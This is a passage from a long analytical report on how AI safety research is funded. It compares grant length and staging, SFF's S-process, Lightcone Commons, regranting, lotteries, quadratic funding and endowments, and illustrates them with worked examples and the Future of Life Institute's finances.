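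Selection may still account for part of the effect. The weighting could use only what was on record, such as publications and past grants. The institute's selectors could also hear about unpublished work and judge a scientist's plans. If they were good at spotting scientists who were about to make a discovery, those scientists would have done better under any funding. The prestige of the appointment may also have brought readers, students and further money.

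Even if selection explained none of the difference in results, the study could not show which feature of the awards mattered. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) points out that Howard Hughes awards were larger and longer than NIH grants and generally came with fewer constraints, so a funder that copied only the length might get a much smaller benefit.

### Length, money and freedom

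Myers and Tham surveyed professors at major American research universities to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and varied its size and duration at random. Only tenured professors said a longer grant would make them more willing to take risks, but professors with and without tenure said it would let them work less hurriedly. They said they would use a larger grant to expand existing projects rather than start unrelated ones. Neither longer nor larger grants made them say they would focus more on accuracy.

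All these effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent longer or larger, a realistic change, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, and valued a 1 per cent increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners behave.

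This does not contradict the Howard Hughes result. One additional grant doesn't change a professor's salary, promotion prospects or other funding, while a Howard Hughes appointment can change most of these. Myers and Tham also told every professor that the hypothetical money could pay for any research project, so their experiment tested the length and size of grants but not the effect of removing conditions.

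Fast Grants, a private programme, began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020. Its application form took less than half an hour, it offered decisions within 48 hours, and it made over 260 grants in its first year. a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, written by the programme's founders, reports a survey that asked recipients what they would do if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Seventy-eight per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot", and 81 per cent said their research would become more ambitious. Sixty-two per cent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

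The founders conclude that ordinary grants keep some of the best scientists from the research they consider most valuable. The survey supports a more modest conclusion, mainly because scientists' wanting to do different research is not evidence that the research would be better. Only 81 recipients took part, all of them had received money from the people running the survey, and the programme had accepted only heads of laboratories or research programmes who were already working on COVID-19. The survey also had no comparison group, and what scientists say they would do with unrestricted money may differ from what they would actually do. One account of the survey describes the imagined money as permanent as well as unconstrained, which would mix the effect of freedom with that of security.

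The Arc Institute, a biomedical organisation in California, is a larger experiment that drew on lessons from Fast Grants. According to Fortune (2023), it launched in 2021 with $650 million in pledges and funds scientists for eight years at a time without tying them to a project. If Arc published how its scientists fared compared with those it nearly chose, other funders could learn much more than from another survey.

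### From a one-year stipend to $160 million

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to independent researchers were at the short end of AI safety funding, often paying for one person's time for a year or less. Suppose a researcher has a 12-month grant, renewal decisions take two months, and they want a month's notice if they are turned down. They must apply after nine months and need something to show by then, so an idea that takes a year to test is a poor choice, even if it is the best one they have.

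These researchers may also value time more than most professors do. Myers and Tham found that scientists with easier access to other funding cared more about money relative to time, and an independent researcher who lives on a single grant has no university salary when it ends. It is less clear whether a longer grant would make these researchers bolder, since it did not do so for professors without tenure. Someone still trying to build a reputation may choose safe projects even on a three-year grant, because they will need a good record when it ends.

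General support gives an organisation more freedom to change direction. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists an early example from November 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years for a group working on alignment methods that might still work on much more capable systems. The group could drop an idea after three months and keep its funding. Its staff would share that freedom only if their managers did not judge them by quick results, whereas Howard Hughes makes its promise directly to the scientist.

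Even the field's biggest recent grants, such as those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, last only two or three years. Howard Hughes has since lengthened its terms from five years to seven. If transformative AI could arrive within a few years, a seven-year grant is less attractive because much of the money may come too late to influence it. Researchers may also have less time to benefit from a new approach, which weakens Manso's argument for trying one.

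Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution shows how a funder can promise a large sum without paying it all at once. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was set up in June 2026, a month before it announced the award. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had led research at the UK AI Security Institute, but the organisation had no track record.

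Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Splitting a grant this way is called staging. Resolution can plan around the full sum and tell candidates that money for growth is available. If Resolution cannot find enough good people, or needs less computing power, Coefficient can keep up to about a third of the money for something else.

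The choice of conditions matters as much as the split. If the $52 million depended on a research breakthrough within a year, Resolution's staff would have reason to choose problems they could solve within a year. The actual conditions, hiring success and computing needs, are easier to check, and failing to prove a theorem does not put the money at risk. In Manso's terms, the funder has avoided paying for early success. But a team can satisfy both conditions while its research makes no progress. Resolution also has a financial reason to grow quickly, so Coefficient has to make sure that "hiring success" means more than filling positions.

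Research results will matter when Resolution seeks more money. It hopes to raise larger sums from several funders once it has shown success with alignment research that AI systems partly carry out. It says the grant should either advance reliable methods of alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. If Coefficient counts a well-documented obstacle as a success when it considers renewal, Resolution's researchers can pursue ideas that may fail. If Coefficient rewards only positive results, the size of the first grant will only have delayed the pressure to choose safe projects.

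### What general support makes harder

Long commitments leave less money for newcomers. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year, $80 million of it through three-year grants. In a typical year only a third of those grants expire, so the funder can redirect about $27 million plus the other $20 million. If it renews most of the expiring grants, newcomers compete for little more than $20 million. For now, Coefficient is growing fast enough to support new groups without cutting old ones, but that will change if its budget levels off.

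General support also tends to go to people with a track record, because a funder that does not ask for a detailed plan needs another reason to trust the applicant. The evidence for flexible funding also mainly concerns established researchers. The Howard Hughes comparison covered scientists who had already distinguished themselves, and in the survey by Myers and Tham, only tenured professors responded to longer grants by taking more risk. Neither study shows what would happen if a funder gave five years of unrestricted funding to someone who had just finished a training programme.

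A third drawback is that a failing research agenda can survive for longer. Manso accepts this, because in some versions of the model the employer does best by promising to keep workers even when it would later prefer to dismiss them. A medical charity may end up funding a few unproductive years in one laboratory. In AI safety, those years might be the ones that matter, and a well-funded group may keep talented people on an agenda that outsiders have stopped believing in. General support makes it easier to change direction, but the managers who decide whether to do so may have built their careers on the old agenda.

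Project grants work better in some cases. A six-month grant lets a funder try an unknown researcher at little cost, and a narrow grant to an established group can pay for its best team without supporting the rest. Short grants may also do less harm in AI safety than Manso's model implies, because the employer in the main version of the model sees only success or failure. Manso notes that an employer who also learns something about the method should use that information in setting pay. AI safety grantmakers often read drafts and talk to researchers, so they can renew a grant because someone tested a hard idea well, even if the idea failed.

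A funder can also offer researchers some support after a grant ends. In Manso's model, an employer may have to dismiss a worker who fails, but can still encourage exploration by promising severance pay. Howard Hughes does something similar by giving investigators a period of phase-out support when it does not renew their terms. Paying an independent researcher for four months after declining to renew a grant would cost far less than another year's grant and would remove much of the fear of trying something difficult. The funder would have to promise the payment at the start, because it can't influence the choice of project if the researcher doesn't expect it.

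### Gifts instead of grants

A 2026 proposal would remove almost all conditions. Its author argues that more grantmakers will not be enough to spend a large influx of new money, because the field lacks people and ideas. The author therefore wants funders to turn a meaningful share of their budgets into gifts, meaning tools that anyone can use. Members would borrow time on a specialised AI model as they would borrow a library book, and would have to prove their skill to use some equipment. Funders would still give grants to well-defined projects with a team in place.

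The diagnosis has some support. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, though its own shortage of grantmakers limits it more. Gifts could ease both shortages. A funder could make one purchase of $10 million in computing time and offer $10,000 worth to each of 1,000 people. To give away the same sum in grants of $200,000, it would have to choose 50 winners. Users wouldn't have to promise a result before trying an idea, and those whose experiments failed would lose only some time in the queue.

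But two people can't use the same computing time, so if 5,000 people wanted it, someone would have to ration it, and ranking their plans would bring back much of the grant system. The author concedes that somebody must still choose what to stock. Staff would also have to vet users if a tool could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

The larger gap is that these gifts provide no income. A student or a salaried engineer could use a shared model in the evenings, but an independent researcher who has just lost a stipend still has to pay rent. Gifts would therefore work best for finding people grantmakers don't yet know. A funder could test this cheaply by opening one such facility for a year and counting how many users with no previous grant produced work that experienced researchers later built on.

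## Should many people, or chance, decide instead of one funder?

When one funder controls most of a field's money, projects it overlooks may get no funding at all. Some funders therefore share the decision with outside advisers, give individuals their own budgets to distribute, or make part of the choice at random.

### The S-process

SFF asks a group of outsiders, whom it calls recommenders, how to give away Jaan Tallinn's money. Software combines their opinions, without a vote, in what SFF calls the S-process. The name is short for "simulation process", because Tallinn and the recommenders can simulate how the grants would change if he relied more on one recommender and less on another.

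Each recommender draws a curve for an applicant, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has. Most curves slope down, since an organisation usually spends its first $100,000 on something more important than its tenth. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The recommenders then take turns, each directing the next portion of money to the applicant where they think it would do the most good.

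Suppose a funder has two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and $500,000 to give in slices of $100,000. The funder trusts Ana slightly more, so his curves give her three slices and Ben two, in the order Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana. The table shows how many points each recommender gives to the first, second and third slice for each organisation.

| Organisation | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
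| B | 7, 5, 1 | 8, 6, 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 1 |

1. Ana gives A its first slice (10 points).
2. Ben gives B its first slice (8 points).
3. Ana gives A its second slice (8 points).
4. Ben gives C its first slice (7 points), because B's second slice is worth only 6 to him.
5. Ana gives A its third slice (6 points), because B's second slice is worth only 5 to her.

A receives $300,000, while B and C receive $100,000 each. If the funder had averaged the two sets of points and funded the highest averages, A would still have received $300,000, but B would have received $200,000 and C nothing. Compared with averaging, taking turns moves $100,000 from B, which both recommenders like, to C, which only Ben wants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result. According to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least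 one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender is excited to fund.

Recommenders can game the turn-taking. If Ben pretends that B is worthless, he spends both his slices on C, and Ana uses her last slice to fund B herself. By Ben's honest points, the grants are then worth 27 instead of 24. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, accepts that such tricks exist but thinks anyone using them would be obvious. The recommenders discuss their curves during the round, so Ben would have to defend giving zero to an organisation he had praised.

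The process has handled growing sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million in its 2024 round, above its earlier estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The 2025 total was $34.92 million, above an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Because recommenders draw their curves past the point where Tallinn's money runs out, SFF could also publish further recommendations for other donors.

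The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a 2025 round with twelve recommenders. Six sat on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might disempower. SFF also added an artificial thirteenth recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. Averaging partly offsets the bias towards projects with a single champion. The artificial recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Its largest grant, $676,000, went to the research organisation FAR AI, which received much less from each of the tracks.

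The funder's weights matter as much as the recommenders' opinions. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per recommender, while the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, or $600,000 per recommender. SFF had expected each track to direct between $2 million and $4 million. Tallinn sets the recommenders' weights and can adjust the final amounts, so the gap probably reflects how much he agreed with each group.

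The main complaint is lack of time. Mowshowitz says that SFF expects about 30 hours of work from a recommender, and that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter. Reading them all would leave about nine minutes for each. He put in more than the expected time, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". A year earlier, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) warned donors that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely on rules of thumb. SFF makes every recommender skim the whole pool and assigns each application to at least one of them for a closer look. An applicant's success may therefore depend on who is assigned to the application and on whether the other recommenders have time to question the verdict.

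### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's platform opens the same method to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year, and runs a round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. According to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what they are giving in the round. If only Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted a project to receive $300,000, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. This removes much of the reason to wait for someone else to pay, because a funder who joins in gets a contribution from the others. A funder can still save money by hiding an interest in a project, as Ben did.

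Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. Habryka recommends about ten hours for a funder who must learn which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who chooses projects directly. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each round. They are allowed to skip applications outside their expertise, which addresses Mowshowitz's complaint but could leave an unusual application without a reader who understands it. The platform's staff give each application a star rating before the evaluators see it, so a few employees can influence which applications get attention.

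Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. An evaluator who directs $2 million in a round earns $40,000, which is $800 an hour for 50 hours of work, or a more reasonable $80 an hour for 500. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to win the trust of rich funders, which they can do by publishing careful reasoning or by agreeing with the funders.

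Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them. Manifund forecast that the platform would give $45 million to AI safety in 2026. The second round is not due to finish until January 2027, so the forecast suggests that the first round distributed more than planned. The total shows that funders will use the platform, but it doesn't show whether the grants were good.

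### Regranting

Applicants to the S-process still have to wait for a round to end, whereas a regrantor can approve a grant within days without persuading anyone else. The strongest argument for regranting is local knowledge. Mowshowitz argues that the best opportunities that outsiders can easily recognise have probably been funded already, so an outside donor is left choosing among projects that others have passed over. Someone who has worked with an unknown researcher has a better reason to fund that person, because they know why nobody else has.

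The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a large scale in 2022. It gave more than 100 people budgets, many of which were hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and by the end of June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. The fund approved their choices by default, after checking mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm. The programme ended when FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could compare its results with those of ordinary grants.

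Manifund started a smaller programme in 2023, with budgets from about $50,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. It publishes proposals and the regrantors' reasons. Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, received some of its first funding through the programme, and SFF recommended $276,000 for it in 2025. Like MATS, Timaeus is a single success, so it does not show how often such grants succeed.

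SFF's Speculation Grants provide a slightly better test. Its regrantors fund some applicants before a round is over, and the software deducts that money from the recommenders' later awards. In 2025, regrantors gave about $6.7 million in early grants to organisations that the recommenders later supported. The early grant was larger than the later recommendation in only seven cases, by $590,000 in total. These figures may overstate how closely the two groups agreed, because they cover only organisations on the final list and leave out any that got an early grant but no later recommendation. The recommenders could also see who had received early money, which may have influenced them.

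Lightcone Commons uses a similar arrangement to learn which regrantors to trust. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the project later wins at least that much in the main round, the first $10,000 of those winnings goes back into the regrantor's budget. Regrantors can therefore keep making grants until too many of their picks fail. However, the rule rewards them for predicting what the evaluators will like, so a regrantor who sees merit in a project that the evaluators miss still loses the money. Habryka encourages funders to make up for this by partly repaying regrantors whose projects nearly won and by giving more to those whose grants turn out well.

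Regranting is attractive because only one person has to say yes to a grant, but this also creates its largest risk. Suppose 40 regrantors each have a 5 per cent chance of recognising an odd but excellent project.

Chance that at least one funds it: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Suppose a project would do serious harm, for instance by publishing a dangerous method, and each regrantor has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one.

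Chance that at least one funds it: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

Both figures assume that every regrantor considers the project and judges it independently. A single grantmaker would miss the excellent project 95 per cent of the time but fund the harmful one only 2 per cent of the time. The FTX Future Fund's checks for harm were a sensible response, since they could stop harmful projects without requiring anyone to agree on the excellent ones. In Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators cannot block one another's grants, although Habryka's organisation can refuse to handle a payment, and a funder can ask to review a regrantor's choices before the money goes out.

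Regranting also favours people whom regrantors already know. A researcher in Nairobi who has never met a regrantor may not learn that the money exists, and a regrantor may find it hard to refuse a friend or housemate. Information about misconduct also spreads through these private networks. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (November 2026) wrote that the field might be back in a freewheeling period like 2022, and asked for a way to report problems that took systemic effects into account. In a reply, Manifund's Austin Chen suggested a kind of court to settle allegations for several organisations. Young worried that a reporting system might have a chilling effect, but also thought that having none was bad. An easier partial remedy is to publish each grant with the regrantor's reasons and connections, as Manifund tries to do, though this would not help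 people who never hear about the money.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers cannot reliably rank good applications, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, perhaps choose a few outstanding ones to fund, and leave the rest to a random draw.

Since 2021 the Swiss National Science Foundation has let its panels draw lots among proposals close to the funding line that they cannot separate on quality. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, has been trialling a broader draw, which includes every application for its small research grants that reviewers judge good enough. The academy has reported more applications, and more awards to researchers from ethnic minorities and to universities that had rarely won before. A draw could have these effects by removing reviewers' preference for familiar names or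 by encouraging applications from people who had expected to lose. But the academy compared rounds before and after the change, so other factors may have contributed.

Lotteries save reviewers some work, because reviewers no longer have to argue about how to rank good proposals. They are less certain to save applicants time. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and in a survey most applicants said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Sixty-three per cent found a lottery acceptable for these exploratory grants, but only 40 per cent supported one for other grants.

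A simple calculation helps explain why applicants kept working. Suppose 100 of 500 applications pass the quality bar, and a lottery gives 25 of those an award worth 2,000 hours of research. Passing the bar then brings a one-in-four chance of the award, which is worth 500 hours on average. Applicants therefore have good reason to keep polishing their proposals until they are sure of passing. Gross and Bergstrom's case for partial lotteries is therefore strongest when the bar is low and applicants know where it is.

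A draw also throws away whatever information the reviewers have. If a funder can pay for a quarter of the proposals above the bar, choosing those with the highest scores instead of drawing lots adds roughly this much value:

Gain = 1.27 × r × s

Here r is the correlation between a proposal's score and its true value, and s is the standard deviation of true values divided by their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of proposals score on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The calculation also assumes that value rises steadily with score. If reviewers are poor judges, with r at only 0.2, and most proposals are about equally valuable (s = 0.3), ranking them adds 8 per cent and is worth doing only if it costs less than that. If a few projects are worth many times more than the rest (s = 2), the same reviewers add 51 per cent.

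Many AI safety funders believe that a few projects account for most of the value, so they have reason to keep ranking proposals even if they rank them badly. They also have less need for a lottery to break ties while they can afford every project above their bar. A lottery suits small first grants to unknown researchers better, since the scores carry little information and little money is at stake. It would also show whether selection works. The funder could compare winners with losers years later to learn what the grants had achieved, because only chance would separate them.

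### Small donors and open reviews

Chance can also select the person who decides. In a donor lottery, many people pay into a pot, and one of them, drawn at random, recommends where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. If 100 people put in $5,000 each, each has a 1 per cent chance of directing $500,000, so on average each still directs $5,000.

A lottery makes it more worthwhile to research where to give. Habryka's 50 hours would make little sense for a donor with $5,000, because at $50 an hour the time would be worth half the gift. For the lottery winner, the same 50 hours would be worth half a per cent of the pot, and the winner would also have enough money to join Lightcone Commons as a funder. The other 99 people can use their time for something else. Adam Gleave, who won the right to direct $100,000 in a 2017 lottery, published a long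 report on the organisations he had considered, and other donors could use it for free.

Donor lotteries don't use the local knowledge of the donors who lose, so a donor who knows about a struggling researcher should give to that researcher directly. The winner may also have poor judgement or unusual views, although a donor who doesn't expect to research where to give risks little by comparison.

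Another way to help small donors is to let them read other people's research. grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects seeking money, lets anyone share an evaluation and helps donors to coordinate. It launched a $1 million round in the summer of 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Open reviews let applicants correct mistakes and let outsiders with relevant knowledge contribute uninvited. But people are reluctant to criticise colleagues in public, and later reviewers may repeat earlier ones. Lightcone Commons hides evaluations from applicants and lets evaluators restrict access further. This probably makes evaluators franker but leaves applicants less able to respond.

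Quadratic funding lets small donors steer a large donor's money without reading anything. The programmer Vitalik Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. People contribute to the projects they like, and a central pool tops up each project until its total F equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions c:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If nine people give a project $100 each, it receives (9 × 10)² = $8,100, of which the pool supplies $7,200. If one person gives $900, the project receives 30² = $900 and the pool adds nothing.

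The formula is meant to solve the public goods problem. With nine equal donors, an extra dollar from any one of them raises the project's total by about $9, so a donor who receives only a ninth of the benefit has the same reason to give as someone who would receive all of it. But the matching pool is limited, and organisers usually scale the matches down to fit it.

Anyone who can pose as several people can exploit this formula. A donor with $900 who opens nine accounts and gives $100 from each raises the match from zero to $7,200. Splitting a sum among n accounts multiplies the project's total by n. Gitcoin, a platform that has used the formula to fund open-source software since 2019, has had to work hard to detect fake accounts. Checking identities does not stop nine real friends from agreeing to support one another's projects, or an organisation from secretly repaying its supporters. Organisers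 can reduce the match for donors who always give to the same projects as each other, but this also penalises people who sincerely favour the same projects.

Even without collusion, quadratic funding suits existential risk research poorly. Future generations cannot contribute, and the people who do may not be able to tell a good alignment agenda from a bad one. A biosecurity group may also be unable to disclose its most important work to them. The method makes more sense for things contributors use themselves, such as shared software or a local meeting place. Manifund tried quadratic funding on community projects in 2024.

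Ordinary matching pledges are a simpler way to give other donors influence. They made up $9.7 million of SFF's recommendations in 2025, and an organisation that accepted one got a boost in the S-process because the pledge would bring in outside money. Lightcone Commons has dropped the boost and lets evaluators judge how much a pledge adds. A commenter on Habryka's announcement warned that when a few donors fund everything, any such scheme could count Moskovitz's money from Coefficient Giving as the outside donation that unlocks more of his money.

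### How different are the deciders?

Spreading a decision among many people helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of k people all correlate with one another at ρ, their average judgement is as accurate as that of this many independent people:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Averaging the opinions of twelve people is worth about as much as averaging four independent opinions if the correlation between them is 0.2, and less than averaging two if it is 0.5. The S-process does not simply average opinions, but correlation weakens it too, because an unusual project needs one champion and twelve similar people are likely to all overlook it.

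SFF's 2025 grants offer a rough test, since the announcement lists how much each track gave to each of 88 projects and organisations. The Main Track backed 60 of them, and the Freedom Track backed 46 of those 60, but the amounts often differed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $46,000 from the Main Track and $1.56 million from the Freedom Track. SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA, received $1.42 million from the Main Track and $77,000 from the Freedom Track. Some of the difference arises because the tracks share costs, so one has less reason to give once another has paid.

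About two thirds of the Fairness Track's money went to projects that received nothing from the Main Track, compared with about a fifth of the Freedom Track's money. The Fairness Track also directed the least money of any track. Recruiting people with other views therefore changed some of the grants, but recommenders who largely agreed on which organisations deserved support directed most of the money.

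The applicants were also a selected group, because to be sure of consideration they needed approval from one of SFF's regrantors before the round. Liron Shapira, a recommender in 2026, told potential applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) that what gets funded comes down to Tallinn's priorities, with extinction risk from AI at the top. It is reasonable for a donor's priorities to guide how his own money is spent, but this limits how far the recommenders can correct him.

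The same people also judge applications in several places. Three of the six recommenders SFF named in 2024 returned in 2025. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, both recommenders in 2025, are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Soares is also president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is another evaluator. Caleb Parikh, who headed the Long Term Future Fund, is an evaluator too, and the fund put money into the platform's first round. An applicant whom these people misjudge at one funder may be misjudged again at another that looks separate.

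The overlap exists partly because few people know the field well enough to judge it. SFF has tried to widen the range with its tracks and, in 2026, with separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Habryka has dropped special tracks because he thinks they are too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. Evaluators join his platform only if he selects them or a funder brings them, so its range of views depends on whom he and the funders already trust.

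## What does an endowment buy, and what does it give up?

Every funder described so far can stop paying, and a researcher who has persuaded an investigator, a panel or a regrantor usually has to persuade them again within three years. The donor of an endowment decides once, handing over capital whose returns can pay for work long after the donor has died or lost interest.

### Three things called endowments

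A research institute can own the capital itself. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1930 with about $5 million. Its professors have permanent posts and no teaching duties, and they don't need to win grants to keep their salaries, so the researchers themselves are independent.

A foundation can also own capital and give the proceeds to others. The Navigation Fund, launched in 2023 with money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, supports AI safety alongside farm animal welfare, climate, criminal justice and open science. The capital makes the foundation independent, but the researchers it supports still have to apply for renewal. If the foundation supports several causes, they also depend on AI safety keeping its share of the budget.

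People also use "endowment" for a large block of one company's shares held for a public mission. The OpenAI Foundation has such a block, and Anthropic announced a similar plan in October 2026. The shares may give the holder influence over the company as well as wealth, but they pay for research only if the holder sells some, borrows against them or receives dividends.

### Spending rules

Take a gift of $250 million that earns 4 per cent a year after inflation. If the trustees spend only the return, they can do so for ever:

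$250M × 0.04 = $10M a year

If they want to spend everything in n years, the yearly sum S depends on the capital E and the return r:

S = E × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Over ten years: $250M × 0.04 / (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) = $31M a year

The permanent endowment takes about 31 years to grant as much as the ten-year fund does in ten. Which is better depends mainly on whether research is worth more now or later.

Real returns vary from year to year, so trustees need a spending rule that keeps salaries steady. Each year, many universities spend 4 to 5 per cent of their endowment's average value over the last three years. Yale combines last year's spending, adjusted for inflation, with a target share of the current value. If the $250 million fell to $150 million in a year, a plain 4 per cent rule would cut spending from $10 million to $6 million. A three-year average would cut it to $8.7 million, and a combination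 with 80 per cent of the weight on last year's spending would cut it to $9.2 million before the inflation adjustment. Smoothing gives an institute time to adjust, but it reduces the capital further if prices do not recover.

American law requires private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company, to distribute about 5 per cent of the value of their investments each year. Reasonable administrative costs of their charitable work count towards the total. Congress introduced a payout requirement in 1969, after complaints that some foundations sheltered fortunes from tax and gave little away. A foundation that earns a real return of 4 per cent and pays out 5 per cent slowly shrinks. After 50 years, the $250 million would be worth about $137 million in today's money. Universities and most public charities are exempt from the payout requirement, and endowed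 medical research organisations such as Howard Hughes face a lower minimum of 3.5 per cent.

A permanent endowment must spend a smaller share of its capital in a field whose expenses rise quickly. If a researcher with a computer budget costs $300,000 a year, the $10 million a year pays for 33 of them. If that cost rises 3 per cent a year faster than inflation, trustees who want to employ the same number for ever can spend only about 1 per cent of the capital each year, which pays for eight. AI safety researchers compete with AI companies for staff and computing power, so a spending rule designed for a philosophy department could fund less of their work each year.

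### What permanence buys

An endowed post removes the main pressure in Manso's model, because a failed first attempt no longer threatens the researcher's income. Albert Einstein spent his two decades at the Institute for Advanced Study largely on a unified theory of physics that never worked, and kept his post throughout.

The institute's record is poor evidence that endowments produce discoveries, because it hired people who were already famous. The physicist Richard Feynman thought its arrangements did harm, because people with no students to teach and no contact with experimenters had nothing to fall back on when their ideas ran out. Even with the endowment, John von Neumann's pioneering computer project there relied heavily on military and atomic energy money, and the institute closed it after his death.

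There is more data on academic tenure, which gives similar job security. In a 2025 study of about 12,000 American academics, Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues found that publication rates rose until tenure, then held steady in laboratory fields and fell in fields such as mathematics and sociology. Tenured researchers wrote more novel papers but fewer highly cited ones. Security may not be the only cause, since people also get older and take on other duties after tenure. These findings only partly support the case for endowments. Secure researchers seem to explore more, but some publish less, and theorists working alone resemble the group whose output fell.

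Independent capital also lets an organisation publish findings that rich donors dislike. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's *Finances* states that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A group that needed money from these sources would risk losing it by doing the same work.

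Money does not provide this freedom if somebody else controls the institution. The Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for existential risk research at Oxford, closed in 2024 after the faculty that housed it had stopped it from raising funds and hiring. An endowment held by the university would have helped only if its terms had protected the institute's right to hire.

### What it gives up

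A fund that spends 4 per cent a year keeps the other 96 per cent invested, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close. The Aaron Diamond Foundation in New York faced a similar choice and decided to spend everything in ten years from 1987. It gave away about $200 million, much of it for AIDS research, while the epidemic was killing more Americans every year. It helped to create a research centre whose director, David Ho, did influential work on combination drug treatment. The foundation closed at the end of 1996, just as this treatment was starting to cut deaths. At a 4 per cent return, a permanent foundation of the same size could have spent only about a third as much in those years. The centre found other money and continued after the foundation closed, and a spend-down fund has to hope its grantees can do the same.

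Donors also choose to spend down because they do not trust later trustees. The industrialist John Olin told his foundation to close within a generation, while people who shared his free-market views still ran it, and it closed in 2005. He had watched the Ford Foundation, where Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation neglected the economic system that had funded it. The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend about $200 billion and close by 2045, but for a different reason. Its founder wants the money spent on problems he thinks people can solve soon.

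A donor can try to prevent drift by writing a narrow purpose into the deed, but in AI safety this might do more harm than the drift. A fund set up in 2015 to study the AI systems that experts then expected could have been barred from studying large language models. Trustees need enough freedom to change what they fund as the risks change, but they can also use that freedom to move to unrelated work they prefer.

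Few people can correct an endowed institute that does poor work. The boards of endowed charities often choose their own successors, and a state attorney general or a court will generally step in over misuse of money but not over dull research. A grantee that does poor work eventually has to explain itself to a funder, whereas an endowed institute can go on for decades. A donor could reduce this problem by letting outside bodies appoint some trustees, or by requiring the institute to close after 20 years unless independent reviewers find it worth continuing. Either protection also gives outsiders a way to threaten researchers whose findings they dislike.

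### The Buterin gift

The field's clearest experiment with a large endowment began in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million. The institute had spent less than $500,000 the year before. The gift was unconditional, and the institute says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

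The table combines tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* with two sets of the institute's accounts, *Statements of Financial Position* and *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Gain or loss on assets | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5M | $16.1M | −$123.6M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | $379.0M | −$150.8M | $11.6M |
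| 2023 | $4.9M | $16.3M | +$0.9M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.1M | $17.4M | none | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $45.2M | $46.2M | none | $4.3M |

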